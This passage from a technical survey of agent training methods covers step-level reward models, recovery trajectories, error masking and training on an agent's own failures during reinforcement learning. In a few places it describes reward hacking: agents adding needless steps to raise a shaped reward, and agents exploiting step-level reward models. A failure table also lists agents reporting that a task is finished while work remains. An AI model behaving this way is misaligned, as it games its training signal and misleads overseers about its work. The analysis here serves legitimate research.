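With the flat bonus, a long failure earns more than a quick success, so the agent learns to take unnecessary steps. Adding up AgentPRM's promise scores would have the same effect, since ten steps with a promise of 0.5 each would earn 5. Its progress scores have the same form as the potential-based bonus, so their intermediate terms cancel when added up.

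Shaping has no effect in ordinary GRPO. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so the bonus adds the same constant to each attempt's total reward, and that constant disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. Shaping can only help methods that assign credit to individual steps, because those methods use the bonus at the step that earned it.

DataPRM's reinforcement-learning experiment used a bonus that doesn't cancel out. Each attempt's reward was half its outcome and half the average of its step scores, and GRPO gave every token in the attempt the same credit. The step scores therefore distinguished between failed attempts but didn't show the agent which steps were good. Two choices limit the harm this bonus can do. Averaging the step scores instead of adding them keeps attempts from earning more reward just by being longer, and the outcome replaces the last step's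 score when the two disagree. As a result, any success earns more than any failure.

The agent can still increase its reward by adding unnecessary steps. An attempt that succeeds in four steps with one correctable error earns 0.94, and adding six needless checks with perfect scores raises this to 0.975. Training could even favour a less successful agent, because one that succeeds 60% of the time with an average step score of 0.70 earns 0.65, while one that succeeds 55% of the time with an average step score of 0.80 earns 0.675.

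A 7-billion-parameter agent trained on both step scores and outcomes beat one trained on outcomes alone, reaching 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two sets of questions about data. The outcome-only agent's entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and its reward stopped rising, while the entropy of the agent trained on both stayed near 0.18. This suggests that the step scores helped mostly by keeping the agent exploring.

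Xi and colleagues also trained agents with AgentPRM's scores on BabyAI and TextCraft, and found that these agents improved more steadily than agents trained with other reward models. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues concludes more generally that step-level models often beat outcome-level ones at selecting answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear and agents may exploit them heavily.

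### RSPO: exploring with one reward and training on another

An agent's success rate can fall while its step rewards keep rising. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop using only step rewards. The average step reward rose throughout training, but the success rate rose at first and then fell. This happened even though the step rewards were based on real outcomes, since they came from a model trained to split each attempt's final reward among its steps.

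RSPO (reward-swap policy optimization) uses the step rewards only for exploration, in a cycle:

1. A copy of the agent trains on step rewards for three updates.
2. The copy attempts tasks, and the system stores these attempts with their outcome rewards in place of the step rewards.
3. The original agent trains on outcome rewards for three updates. Seven eighths of the data are its own attempts, and one eighth are the stored attempts with the highest outcome rewards.
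4. The updated agent starts the next cycle.

The stored attempts come from a different model, so the method also shifts the clipping range for their probability ratios. Without this shift, clipping would discard useful data.

| Success rate, 1.5B agent | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0% | 65.1% |
| GRPO with RSPO | 74.7% | 70.6% |
| GiGPO | 88.8% | 67.4% |
| GiGPO with RSPO | 90.4% | 75.3% |
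| PPO | 68.0% | 57.3% |
| PPO with RSPO | 76.6% | 69.3% |

RSPO also raised success in all six comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter agent, by 1.8 to 6.5 points. Each condition had three training runs, and many of the individual gains are within the spread between runs, but gains in all twelve comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance. When the copy was trained on outcome rewards instead, success on WebShop was 64.1%, about the same as with plain GRPO. The gain therefore seems to come from the different behaviour that step rewards encourage, not just from reusing old attempts.

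The comparison favours RSPO because the researchers gave every method 150 updates but counted only those of the final agent. The copy trains for another 150 updates and makes its own attempts, so RSPO uses roughly twice the computing power. They didn't test whether GRPO would catch up with the same computing power. RSPO is also sensitive to which stored attempts it reuses. Choosing them at random lowered success on WebShop from 70.6% to 12.8%, probably because most early attempts were failures.

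### Tasks the reward model never saw

Developers often want to use an existing reward model on a new kind of task, but the evidence on this is mostly negative. Qiu and colleagues tested six step-level models on DABStep, all built for reasoning problems, mainly in mathematics. When choosing the best of 16 attempts, the models scored between 23.6% and 34.2%, all below the 38.0% from majority voting. Four scored below the 29.6% implied for a single attempt. Size didn't help much. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 29.1% with 16 attempts to choose from, down from 31.3% with eight.

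The same problem appears on agent tasks. In the best-of-8 tests by Oh and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning reward model averaged 33.6% and 54.9% with the two agents, almost exactly the same as choosing at random. The progress advantage did better without any training for those tasks. It also transferred to some extent across agents, with scores from Gemma4-4B predicting the success of two other models' airline attempts with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. It is therefore a sensible first thing to try in a new domain if the developer has a suitable reference model.

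Reward models trained for a domain seem to transfer within it. DataPRM learned from tasks based on GitHub files and worked on separate data-analysis benchmarks, whereas Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM only in the environments it was trained for. The software-repair experiment used an existing reward model on tasks it wasn't trained for, but the model beat random branching by only 2.4 points, or 12 tasks. Li and colleagues warn that this model may prefer longer replies.

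A reward model's accuracy on labelled steps may not reveal these problems, since the survey found that accuracy doesn't always predict how useful the model is. A better test is to hold out a whole family of tasks and use the model to choose among 4, 8 and 16 attempts at each task. If the model can't beat majority voting, or if success falls as the number of attempts grows, its scores aren't reliable enough to add to the training reward.

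## Training on recorded mistakes and their repair

Developers can add examples of mistakes and their repair to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. These examples show an agent how to recover from an error, such as the booking agent's edit to the wrong function, whereas a low score from a step-level reward model only marks where the error happened.

Clean demonstrations don't show how to recover from mistakes, although an agent working alone often has to. If an agent makes an error on 2% of steps and repairs none of its errors, on average about 25 of the steps in a 60-step task come after at least one mistake. More clean demonstrations can lower the error rate, but they don't show the agent what to do after an error.

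Learning to repair a mistake is also different from learning to avoid it. *PivotOPD* (2026) replayed 72 decisive mistakes from ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores. An agent trained on the turns after such mistakes recovered more often than one trained only to avoid them, with a reported gain of 26.9%.

### How to make a recovery trajectory

A recovery trajectory is a record in which an agent makes a mistake, notices it and repairs it. The fullest procedure has seven steps:

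1. **Obtain a failure.** The developer runs an agent on tasks that have a verifier and keeps the failed attempts. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, save a snapshot of the machine before the verifier runs, so that the verifier can't alter the state they later restore.
2. **Find the root cause.** Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, define it as the earliest action that the agent never undoes and without which it could still have completed the task.
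3. **Cut the record** at the root cause or some steps later, and restore the environment to that point from a snapshot or by replaying the recorded actions.
4. **Produce a repair.** A stronger model, or the same model with hints about the mistake, continues from the cut to the end of the task.
5. **Verify the repair.** The developer keeps it only if the verifier accepts the finished task. Xie and colleagues also discard repairs that break the task's rules, contain malformed tool calls or repeat useless commands.
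6. **Remove the hints**, so that the training example contains only what the agent would see in use.
7. **Keep the mistake out of the loss**, so that training reinforces the repair but not the error.

Some methods skip the second step. *Reflective Recovery* (2026), which covers reasoning problems, not agents, cuts each failed attempt off at an intermediate step, samples new continuations and keeps the ones that reach the right answer. This takes little compute, but some of the cuts will come before the mistake. Xie and colleagues continue from the state where the failed attempt ended. Their teacher model is told that the attempt failed but not which tests it failed, so it has to work out the cause from the history.

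They also leave a short recovery prompt in the training input, whereas Hu and colleagues remove every warning. An agent trained with the prompt practices repairing work when prompted. In ordinary use it gets no such prompt and has to notice the problem itself, which may be harder than repairing it.

The fifth step limits what the agent can learn because it keeps failures that no model repaired, or that no one can undo, out of the training set. The examples therefore overrepresent mistakes that are easy to fix.

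### Masking the mistake

The masked loss is −Σ mₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ), where mₜ is 0 if the action aₜ is a mistake and 1 otherwise. The mistake still appears in the history hₜ of every later step, so the agent learns the repair as a response to it. Masking stops training from making the mistake more likely but doesn't make it less likely, so the error rate has to fall for other reasons.

*SWE-Mirror* (2025) compares three ways of training on software-repair demonstrations that contain errors. Training on every action risks teaching the errors, and deleting the erroneous turns removes the situation that the next action responds to. Masking gave the best results for both the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models at every amount of data. The larger model's success rate rose from 6.2% to 35.6% after training on 4,096 masked trajectories, but most of that gain presumably comes from the demonstrations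 rather than from masking. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a benefit from masking of just over 2 points. Its program masks each action that caused an error message, unless the agent was running tests or reproducing a bug, where error messages are expected.

### Corrections straight after the error

The simplest way to collect repairs is to have a stronger model correct the agent as it works. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called STeP, described in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat on half of about 5,600 expert trajectories, then ran it on the tasks in the other half. The teacher, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, judged each action as it happened. When it found an error, it wrote a reflection and a corrected action in the first person, as if the agent had noticed the problem itself. The researchers kept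 the 708 corrected trajectories that completed the task and retrained the original model on these and the first half of the expert data, with the errors masked.

The tests covered WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, which simulates science experiments. Scores are average rewards between 0 and 1, with partial credit on WebShop and SciWorld.

| Training data for LLaMA2-7B-chat | Average reward |
|---|---|
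| Half of the expert trajectories | 0.624 |
| All of the expert trajectories | 0.636 |
| Half, plus 708 corrected trajectories, errors not masked | 0.665 |
| Half, plus 708 corrected trajectories, errors masked | 0.672 |

Doubling the clean data added 0.012, while the much smaller set of corrected trajectories added 0.048. Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 9.2% over the full expert set, but the averages in their table differ by about 6%. With two other base models, STeP beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of only 0.006 and 0.013, and both models got worse on SciWorld.

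The case for masking is weaker here than in software repair. Masking raised the average by only 0.007 and lowered success on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 82% to 72%, or 14 fewer tasks out of 140. The researchers suggest that ALFWorld tolerates wrong actions, so a model trained on them may benefit from exploring more. Opening the wrong cupboard in a simulated kitchen wastes one turn, but a wrong edit to a shared file can do much more harm, so this result isn't a good reason for a developer to drop the mask.

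STeP's corrections always come in the turn after the error, so its training data has no examples of an agent building on a mistake for ten turns and then having to undo the damage.

### PALADIN: repairs for failing tools

Tools are a second source of failures. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues (2026) inserted failures such as timeouts, API errors and malformed results into recorded tool-use conversations from the ToolBench dataset. They cut each conversation at the failure and had GPT-5 write the rest, including a recovery marked with a tag. This produced more than 50,000 trajectories. The training loss has an extra term for the words after the recovery tag, so the repair counts for more than the ordinary steps.

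PALADIN also helps the agent at run time. When a tool fails, the system finds the most similar case in a list of about 55 failures and carries out the recovery action stored with it. Vuddanti and colleagues compared the whole system with the untrained model, an agent trained only on successful ToolBench conversations, and two methods that correct tool calls (CRITIC and ToolReflect). The table shows task success on their own benchmark, which mixes normal conversations with failing ones.

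| Model | Untrained | Trained on successes only | PALADIN without look-up | Better of CRITIC and ToolReflect | PALADIN in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.6% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 72.8% | 78.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.5% | 60.4% | 66.3% | 74.4% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 47.3% | 42.7% | 68.9% | 78.7% |
| AM-Thinking | 52.9% | 56.8% | 70.9% | 72.9% | 81.2% |

Compared with training on successes, recovery training alone changed task success by between −4.6 and +14.1 points, with an average gain of about 4. The look-up added another 20 points on average. This comparison takes the third column from a separate experiment and assumes that it used the same benchmark, which the starting figures mostly support. However, the text of that experiment gives the full system's success with Gemma as 87.4%, compared with 78.4% in the main results. Most of the reported gain therefore seems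 to come from giving the agent a recovery action when it needs one.

The agent's recovery rate improved more. With Gemma, the agent recovered from 32.8% of failures after training on successes, 61.4% after recovery training and 89.7% with the look-up. The rise from 32.8% to 89.7% is 57 percentage points, although the abstract describes it as a 57% relative improvement.

GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the training repairs and graded the results, so an agent that had learned GPT-5's style of recovery may have had an advantage. The tasks are also short: PALADIN's efficiency score is 1 divided by the average number of steps, and its values of 0.31 to 0.38 on this benchmark imply about three steps per task. The results are evidence about how agents react to an error message, but they provide little evidence about how agents handle a mistake that surfaces many turns later.

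### Errors that desktop agents make themselves

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, work with agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They build training data by growing a tree of attempts for each of 20,000 tasks. Each tree starts with four ordinary attempts and then grows for 32 rounds, adding up to two new branches per round:

- The first branch looks for new mistakes. The system samples several next actions at each point of the successful attempts and has a critic model judge them. It restarts the agent where the largest share of actions was wrong, with a bonus for points it has rarely tried.
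- The second branch repairs a known mistake. A model compares a failed attempt with its neighbours in the tree, picks out the step where it went wrong and writes advice. Another model then continues from that point with the advice.

Attempts in the tree mix good and bad steps, so the researchers train only on the steps that their critics judge correct, with everything earlier as context. The critics' judgments matched people's about 90% of the time. This filtering is a stricter form of masking, and it also lets the researchers use the good steps from failed attempts.

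One experiment tested whether the source of the mistakes matters by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 steps of data in four mixtures. The human data came from AgentNet, a public set of demonstrations with people's mistakes and corrections left in. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop.

| Training data | Success after taking over from an error | OSWorld, single attempt | OSWorld, all four attempts |
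|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps without corrections | 10.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| 90% the same, 10% human corrections | 11.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| 90% the same, 10% corrections of agents' errors | 19.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| 90% ordinary steps and 10% corrections, all from agents | 22.1% | 21.4% | 14.1% |

Replacing human corrections with corrections of agents' errors raised single-attempt success by 2.7 points, or about 10 tasks, and nearly doubled success from a faulty starting point. The fourth mixture also changes the ordinary steps, so the table doesn't show whether the repairs caused that last gain.

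Recovery data also seems to improve reliability more than average success. In a separate comparison, each way of collecting data had a similar budget for running the agent. Training on data from 36 ordinary attempts per task gave 18.1% success on a single attempt and 8.6% on all four attempts (pass^4). Data from four ordinary attempts and 64 repair branches gave 19.5% and 12.1%. Using the 64 branches to find new mistakes instead gave 19.6% and 9.1%. The final 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 steps, reached 47.4% on a single attempt and 33.8% on all four, compared with 34.1% and 15.5% for OpenCUA-32B, an earlier open model of the same size.

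Single-attempt success peaked at 21.4% when corrections made up 10% of the steps. At 30%, it fell to 14.8%, which was worse than with no corrections. Bu and colleagues also found that even their final agent sometimes wasted its turns repeatedly rechecking its work.

### CUA-Recovery: mistakes that stay hidden

Hu and colleagues address the long delay that the other methods mostly leave out. They start from MyPCBench, a set of 184 tasks on the simulated computer of one office worker, with 17 applications for tasks such as email, banking and shopping. A program joins tasks into workflows in which the result of one task becomes an input to the next. For example, the program might remove the number of trophies to order from an instruction, so that the agent has to find it in a document first. Another program carries out each workflow correctly and records the right value at every step, so a failure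 can be traced back to the first wrong value. There are 477 workflows, 377 for training and 100 for testing, and a typical one takes an efficient agent 85 to 150 steps.

Six agents attempted the workflows: GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K3 and three open models. Annotators then labelled 619 failures from the test workflows.

| Root cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 36.1% | The agent counts nine award categories in a document that lists ten, and orders nine trophies |
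| Termination | 23.5% | The agent reports that it has finished while work remains, or uses up its steps |
| Planning | 21.2% | The agent summarises a project document that it never opened |
| Execution | 19.1% | The agent opens the computer's own calendar instead of the shared one |

Only 19.1% of these failures began with a wrong click or keystroke. The researchers estimate that such errors account for 84.3% of root causes in AgentNet and 71.2% in GUI-Reflection, a dataset with inserted errors, based on 100 trajectories from each.

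The delay between an error and its first visible evidence is the more important finding. The error became visible by the end of the record in 602 of the 619 failures. It surfaced three or more steps after the root cause in 78.1% of cases, with a median delay of 17 steps, and in 361 failures the evidence appeared only at the last step. An agent trained only on corrections made one turn after the error has seen few situations like these.

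Running out of steps is the labeled cause of 12.7% of the failures, although it usually results from earlier problems. The figures also describe weaker agents better than strong ones, because 83% of the test states come from the three open models, which solved only 5% to 18% of the original tasks in three tries.

To make the training data, the researchers cut each failed attempt at up to six points, from 0 to 25 steps after the root cause. The base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then tried to finish the task with hints. The first hint identified the wrong step, the second added the observation that contradicted it, and the third also listed the affected data. The model got eight tries with each hint. If all 24 failed, a stronger teacher got one try with the third hint. The researchers added the first repair that the verifier accepted to the training set, after removing the hint and checking the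 repair for information that could only have come from it. This produced 8,577 verified repairs, averaging 60 steps each including the faulty history. The teacher made 3,350 attempts, so at least 61% of the repairs came from the base model.

A hint can still affect a training example after the developer deletes it. If the record stops right after the root cause and nothing in it points to a mistake, a repair that goes straight back to the wrong step has no visible reason. Training on many such examples could teach the agent to check its work regularly or to distrust work that is fine.

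Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on the repairs alone, with the faulty history as context. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on an equal number of tokens from successful attempts at the same workflows. In the recovery tests, the agents continued from the base model's own failures without being told that anything was wrong.

| Measure | Base model | Trained on successes | Trained on repairs |
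|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery: notices the error | 19.9% | 23.6% | 35.2% |
| Recovery: partial credit | 5.0% | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| Recovery: completes the task (pass@3) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MyPCBench from a clean start (pass@3) | 9.2% | 13.8% | 24.5% |
| Odysseys from a clean start (pass@3) | 24.1% | 28.4% | 34.9% |

Training on repairs worked better than training on successes on every measure, which is the best evidence here that agents can learn something from repairs that they don't learn from clean demonstrations. But the agent improved much more at noticing errors than at fixing them. When it took control 20 or 25 steps after the root cause, it completed no tasks. Across all six original agents, attempts succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent noticed the problem and 12.2% when it didn't. The awareness measure also covers only histories that contain an error, so an agent that always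 suspected an error would get a perfect score.

The clean-start gains are larger, but MyPCBench isn't an independent test, because the researchers built the training workflows from its tasks. Training on successful attempts has the same advantage, so the comparison between the two kinds of training is still fair. Odysseys, a set of 200 tasks on live websites, is outside the training environment. Training on repairs scores 6.5 points higher there than training on successes, which is within the 95% margin of about 9 points if the two results are treated as independent.

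The clean-start results also don't show that single-attempt success rose, because a task counts as solved if any of three runs succeeds. If the agent solves a task with probability p, pass@3 is between p and 3p, so pass@1 is between one third of pass@3 and pass@3 itself.

| Training | Possible pass@1, MyPCBench | Possible pass@1, Odysseys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1–9.2% | 8.0–24.1% |
| Successes | 4.6–13.8% | 9.5–28.4% |
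| Repairs | 8.2–24.5% | 11.6–34.9% |

The ranges overlap, so pass@3 alone can't rule out that single-attempt success stayed the same. For that to happen, the base model would have to solve the same few tasks every time, while the trained model solved many more tasks but each only occasionally. This seems unlikely, but averaging the three runs instead of taking the best would show whether single-attempt success improved, without any new runs.

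### Invented, injected and real errors

Developers can also add mistakes to the records themselves. In one variant of *Agentic-DPO* (2026), a program inserts a wrong but valid tool call into an expert's record, followed by a short thought that the previous call failed. The expert's next action stays the same. This method needs no environment, but the inserted mistake changes nothing that the agent would have to undo.

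| Source of errors | What it needs | What the agent practises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: written into a finished record | Demonstrations only | Carrying on after a wrong step | The mistake causes no damage, and the correction usually follows at once |
| Injected: a tool fails during the task | A real or simulated tool that can fail | Responding to faults outside its control | The developer chooses the faults, which may not match those in use |
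| Real: an agent's own failed attempts | A verifier and an environment that can return to an earlier state | Finding and undoing its own wrong decisions | Expensive to collect, and out of date once the agent changes |

None of these studies compares all three sources with everything else held equal. Bu and colleagues come closest, with an experiment in which corrections of agents' errors helped about four times as much as corrections of human errors. Xie and colleagues argue that hand-written errors don't match the ones agents make. Their 9-billion-parameter model solves 34.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hand-written errors solves 19.3%. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of the error source, because the two started from different models and Xie and colleagues also used reinforcement learning.

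If an environment can be restored to an earlier state, developers should probably collect real errors first, then inject faults to cover tool problems that rarely occur during collection. Invented errors are a fallback for environments that can't be restored. Some of the errors can come from models other than the one being trained. Bu and colleagues, for example, used data from three agents that were all different models from the ones they trained. But fine-tuning changes which mistakes an agent makes, and a fixed set of repairs covers only the old ones. Collecting new failures and repairs during reinforcement learning keeps the examples current.

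## Learning from the agent's own errors during reinforcement learning

A fixed set of repairs becomes less useful as the agent learns to avoid the mistakes it covers. Suppose the untrained booking agent edits the wrong function in 30 of 100 attempts and skips the tests in 10, and the developer collects repairs in the same proportion. If training lowers the counts to 3 and 9, three quarters of the repairs still address a mistake that now causes a quarter of the failures. Some researchers therefore build training material from the errors the agent makes during training.

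### How much fixed material loses

The closest test of this changes the agent's training tasks rather than repairing its errors. *DeliveryGym* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent as a courier in a simulated city, with shifts of up to 60 turns and net income as the main reward. After every 200 training attempts, the system measured how often the agent broke traffic rules, got stuck at obstacles or planned several orders badly, then aimed 70% of new tasks at the weakest skills. After 100 updates, this agent earned 18% more than one trained on uniformly sampled tasks, and 10% more than one whose tasks stayed fixed on its initial weaknesses. Targeting the initial weaknesses therefore raised earnings by about 7% over uniform sampling, and updating the targets during training raised them by a further 10%.

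The effect is smaller in mathematics. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares hints a model prepared in advance with hints it wrote during training. In three settings, the hints written during training raised the average test score by 1.1, 1.5 and 2.9 points.

However, Hu and colleagues got large gains from repairs collected in advance. Their agent trained on the repairs only once, so the repairs had little time to become outdated. Starting with a fixed set seems reasonable, but staleness probably matters more in a long reinforcement-learning run.

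### Fission-GRPO: several new attempts from each error

*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that has to cancel a flight. The tool returns an error because the customer has already checked in. The agent invents a "force" option, which the tool rejects, and then repeats the same call until the conversation fails.

The researchers wanted to train small models out of such loops. Their training set has 630 decisions taken from longer conversations, each with the history so far and the correct tool call. One round works as follows:

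1. The agent answers each decision eight times, and GRPO updates it in the usual way.
2. A program flags every answer with a malformed call, or with a function or argument that doesn't match the correct call.
3. An error simulator, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, reads the failed call and the correct one and writes a short error message like one a real tool might return. Malformed calls get a standard message.
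4. The system adds the failed call and the message to the conversation and stores the result. It uses the newest errors first, so that they match the agent's current behaviour.
5. Once it has enough errors, the agent makes a group of new attempts from each one, and a second GRPO update trains on their scores.

The new attempts help because they produce more groups with both successes and failures. With a pass/fail reward, if an error message increases the success rate on a decision from 2% to 30%, the share of groups of eight attempts with mixed results rises from 15% to 94%. Zhang and colleagues also give partial credit, so the attempts in their groups rarely all get the same reward to begin with, and the benefit is probably smaller.

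No tools run during this training. The agent practises choosing its next call after an error message, but it never has to undo damage from many turns earlier. The method also requires the correct call for every decision, which developers seldom have for a task like software repair.

The main test was the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which the agent uses simulated tools and may retry up to 20 times after an error. The error messages came from the benchmark's own tools, so the agent no longer had help from the simulator.

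| Success on BFCL | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.8% | 19.4% | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 17.1% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Best other reinforcement-learning method | 16.1% | 38.8% | 44.9% |
| Fission-GRPO, same message for every error | 17.8% | 37.3% | 44.0% |
| Fission-GRPO, simulated messages | 20.4% | 40.9% | 46.8% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 800 tasks, in which case each gain over GRPO falls just within the 95% margin of error. But similar gains at all three model sizes are unlikely to be luck. Extra computing power doesn't explain them either, since with the same number of updates on the 8B model, GRPO reached 41.8% and Fission-GRPO 46.8%. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, single-attempt success rose from 39.1% with GRPO to 51.3% with Fission-GRPO, although another method did better on two of the five customer-service tests at that size.

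Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to recovery. The 8B agent's recovery rate, averaged over the four BFCL categories, rose from 37.0% with GRPO to 42.7% with Fission-GRPO. Almost all of this gain came from three categories. In the fourth, where the user had left out a necessary detail, the rate rose only from 34.5% to 34.8%. The share of attempts that succeeded without any error rose from 27.0% to 28.8%, which accounts for about 1.8 of the 4.0 points gained overall, so preventing errors contributed nearly as much as repairing them. The published rates also imply that, with both methods, about 30% of attempts failed without triggering an error message, and practice in responding to error messages does little to prevent such failures.

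Zhang and colleagues argue that corrections collected in advance quickly become outdated, but they never trained an agent on such corrections. The version they call static still uses the agent's current errors, but always gives the same message, which tells the agent to check its format, function name and arguments. It beat GRPO by 0.6 to 1.3 points, and the simulated messages added another 2.6 to 3.6, so most of the gain came from what the messages contained. Success fell when corrective updates were less frequent, but the agent also received fewer of them in total, so it may have just had less practice.

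### SENTINEL: new tasks from observed failures

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, leave the failed attempt behind and write new tasks that call for the same skill. Three components form a loop:

- The *solver* is the agent in training. It attempts customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, and GRPO updates it.
- The *controller* reads a sample of the solver's failures and successes after every 12 batches. A language model looks for recurring errors, such as choosing the wrong variant of a product, and compares them with those from earlier rounds. The controller then writes instructions for new tasks.
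- The *proposer* writes up to ten new tasks each time. It first carries out a valid series of tool calls in the shop and then writes a customer request that those calls would satisfy, so each task has a known solution. If the solver confuses products, the request might involve two jackets that differ only in size.

The prompt in the paper's appendix describes a narrower method, in which the proposer rewrites the request of a failed task but keeps the same correct actions. If the experiments worked that way, the new tasks were less varied than the main description suggests.

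The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, using customers and orders it hadn't seen in training. The agent got no hints in training, so none had to be removed for testing.

| Retail tasks | Untrained | Reinforcement learning on fixed tasks | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds (pass@1) | 66.4% | 69.0% | 74.9% |
| Two out of two succeed (pass^2) | 51.6% | 55.6% | 60.5% |
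| Three out of three succeed (pass^3) | 43.2% | 47.4% | 51.2% |

SENTINEL raised single-attempt success but didn't make that success more repeatable than ordinary training on fixed tasks did. Pass^3 was 68% of pass@1 with SENTINEL and 69% with fixed tasks.

The difference was larger when the model started out stronger. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,872 trajectories brought the same model to 74.3%. Reinforcement learning on the fixed tasks then lowered it to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks led the agent to repeat tool calls or exploit the reward, but they don't measure either.

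The agent's failures changed as training went on. In early rounds, it mostly failed by omitting needed actions, such as calculating a price difference. In later rounds, it more often chose the right action but took it without asking the customer to confirm. Such a shift would make a fixed set of corrections outdated, though the paper gives only examples of it, not counts. The paper also lacks a comparison in which the proposer adds new tasks that don't target the agent's failures, so the advantage could come from the targeting, the supply of new tasks or the way the proposer writes them.

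### Environments as Scaffold: feedback that explains more

An agent may also fail to learn from its errors because the environment gives too little information about them. If it builds a circuit wrongly and reads only that it has connected the wire, it can't tell what to fix. Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, change the feedback during training in two ways. *Action guidance* suggests the next steps, and *observation enrichment* adds information about the current state, such as which part of the circuit still has no power.

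The help follows a schedule and doesn't depend on the agent's errors. In a pilot on SciWorld's simulated science experiments, action guidance worked better early in training and observation enrichment worked better later. The main experiments therefore used guidance for the first 100 training steps and enrichment for the next 100, each with a probability of 0.5. The researchers tested every agent without either kind of help.

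Yuan and colleagues compared normal and enriched training for two model sizes and three reinforcement-learning methods. Enriched training raised the average score in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.6 points (2.8 on average). The SciWorld score rose in every comparison. On BFCL, 14 of the 24 category scores rose, 6 fell and 4 stayed the same. They tested every five steps and reported the best score from each run, which inflates the scores for both kinds of training and favours whichever fluctuates more.

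Group-based methods also need the same feedback for every attempt in a group. If only some attempts get a hint and succeed because of it, GRPO credits their actions for the hint's effect. When the researchers assigned feedback at random within groups, success on SciWorld fluctuated sharply.

Enriched feedback didn't help on the hardest tasks. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, neither model ever earned a positive reward.

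### Training with help that later disappears

An agent can learn to depend on help that it won't have in use. To estimate the risk, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reliance ρ of a correct attempt as the logarithm of its probability with the hint divided by its probability without it. If p_h is the success rate with the hint and ρ is the average reliance over correct attempts, the success rate without the hint satisfies

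p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ)

If an agent succeeds 60% of the time with the hint, a reliance of 0.5 means it will succeed at least 36% of the time without it, while a reliance of 3 guarantees only 3%. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues reports this measure, but a developer could calculate it from the model's probabilities.

Fission-GRPO's simulator is given the correct call, so its error messages might reveal the answer. Two human annotators judged that 96 of 100 messages did not. But messages that don't reveal the answer can still be unrealistic. The simulator is told that the call has failed and asked to write the error the system would return. If the booking agent reserves a room for the wrong night, a real booking tool would accept the call, but the simulator would write an error message. An agent trained this way may learn to wait for errors that real tools don't send. No experiment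 tests for this, but it would fit the 30% of attempts that still failed with no error message.

Yuan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the help affects what the agent learns. In their enriched training environment, some file commands also returned the current folder's full path. The researchers then asked agents to predict each command's output. Agents from the enriched environment increasingly predicted the longer output, while the others kept predicting the normal one. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent absorbed the extra information, but it also means the agent expects output that the real tools won't give.

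The gains on other tasks suggest that this did little harm overall, but all three 4B agents did worse after enriched training on BFCL tasks that lack a necessary detail. Their scores fell by 2, 7 and 3 points. The researchers suspect that the hints taught the agents to act when they should have asked for the missing detail. Each drop is within the margin of error for 100 tasks, and the 8B agents showed no such pattern.

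### Losing earlier abilities

Training that concentrates on current failures gives the agent less practice at what it already does well. Ordinary GRPO already causes some forgetting. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately in five domains and saved checkpoints along the way. The final checkpoints solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three checkpoints. Some of this gap may be due to chance. If a run has ten checkpoints and each solves a given task half the time, at least three will solve it in 95% of cases, while the final one will solve it in only 50%, even with no forgetting.

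When Liu and colleagues retested their retired software tasks, the share that the agent solved in all four attempts had fallen from about 87% to about 70% over 150 training steps. On one of the three task collections, attempts that ended early because of an invalid call or excessive length rose from 3 to 28 in 1,200. Each of these scores −1, so they could explain up to four of the ten points of lost reward. Practising old tasks would help with forgotten skills, but these format errors probably need a separate fix.

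There is no clear evidence that training on current errors makes forgetting worse. Fission-GRPO slightly raised success without errors, and SENTINEL improved the fine-tuned model that ordinary reinforcement learning made worse. Both methods also keep training on their original tasks. But neither group retested tasks the agent had mastered earlier, and average success can rise even if the agent gets worse at those tasks. Kang and colleagues reserve 30% of training for the normal mix of tasks, though they don't test whether that is enough to prevent forgetting. If success on mastered tasks falls, a developer can raise that share.

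## Choosing which faults to inject into the training environment

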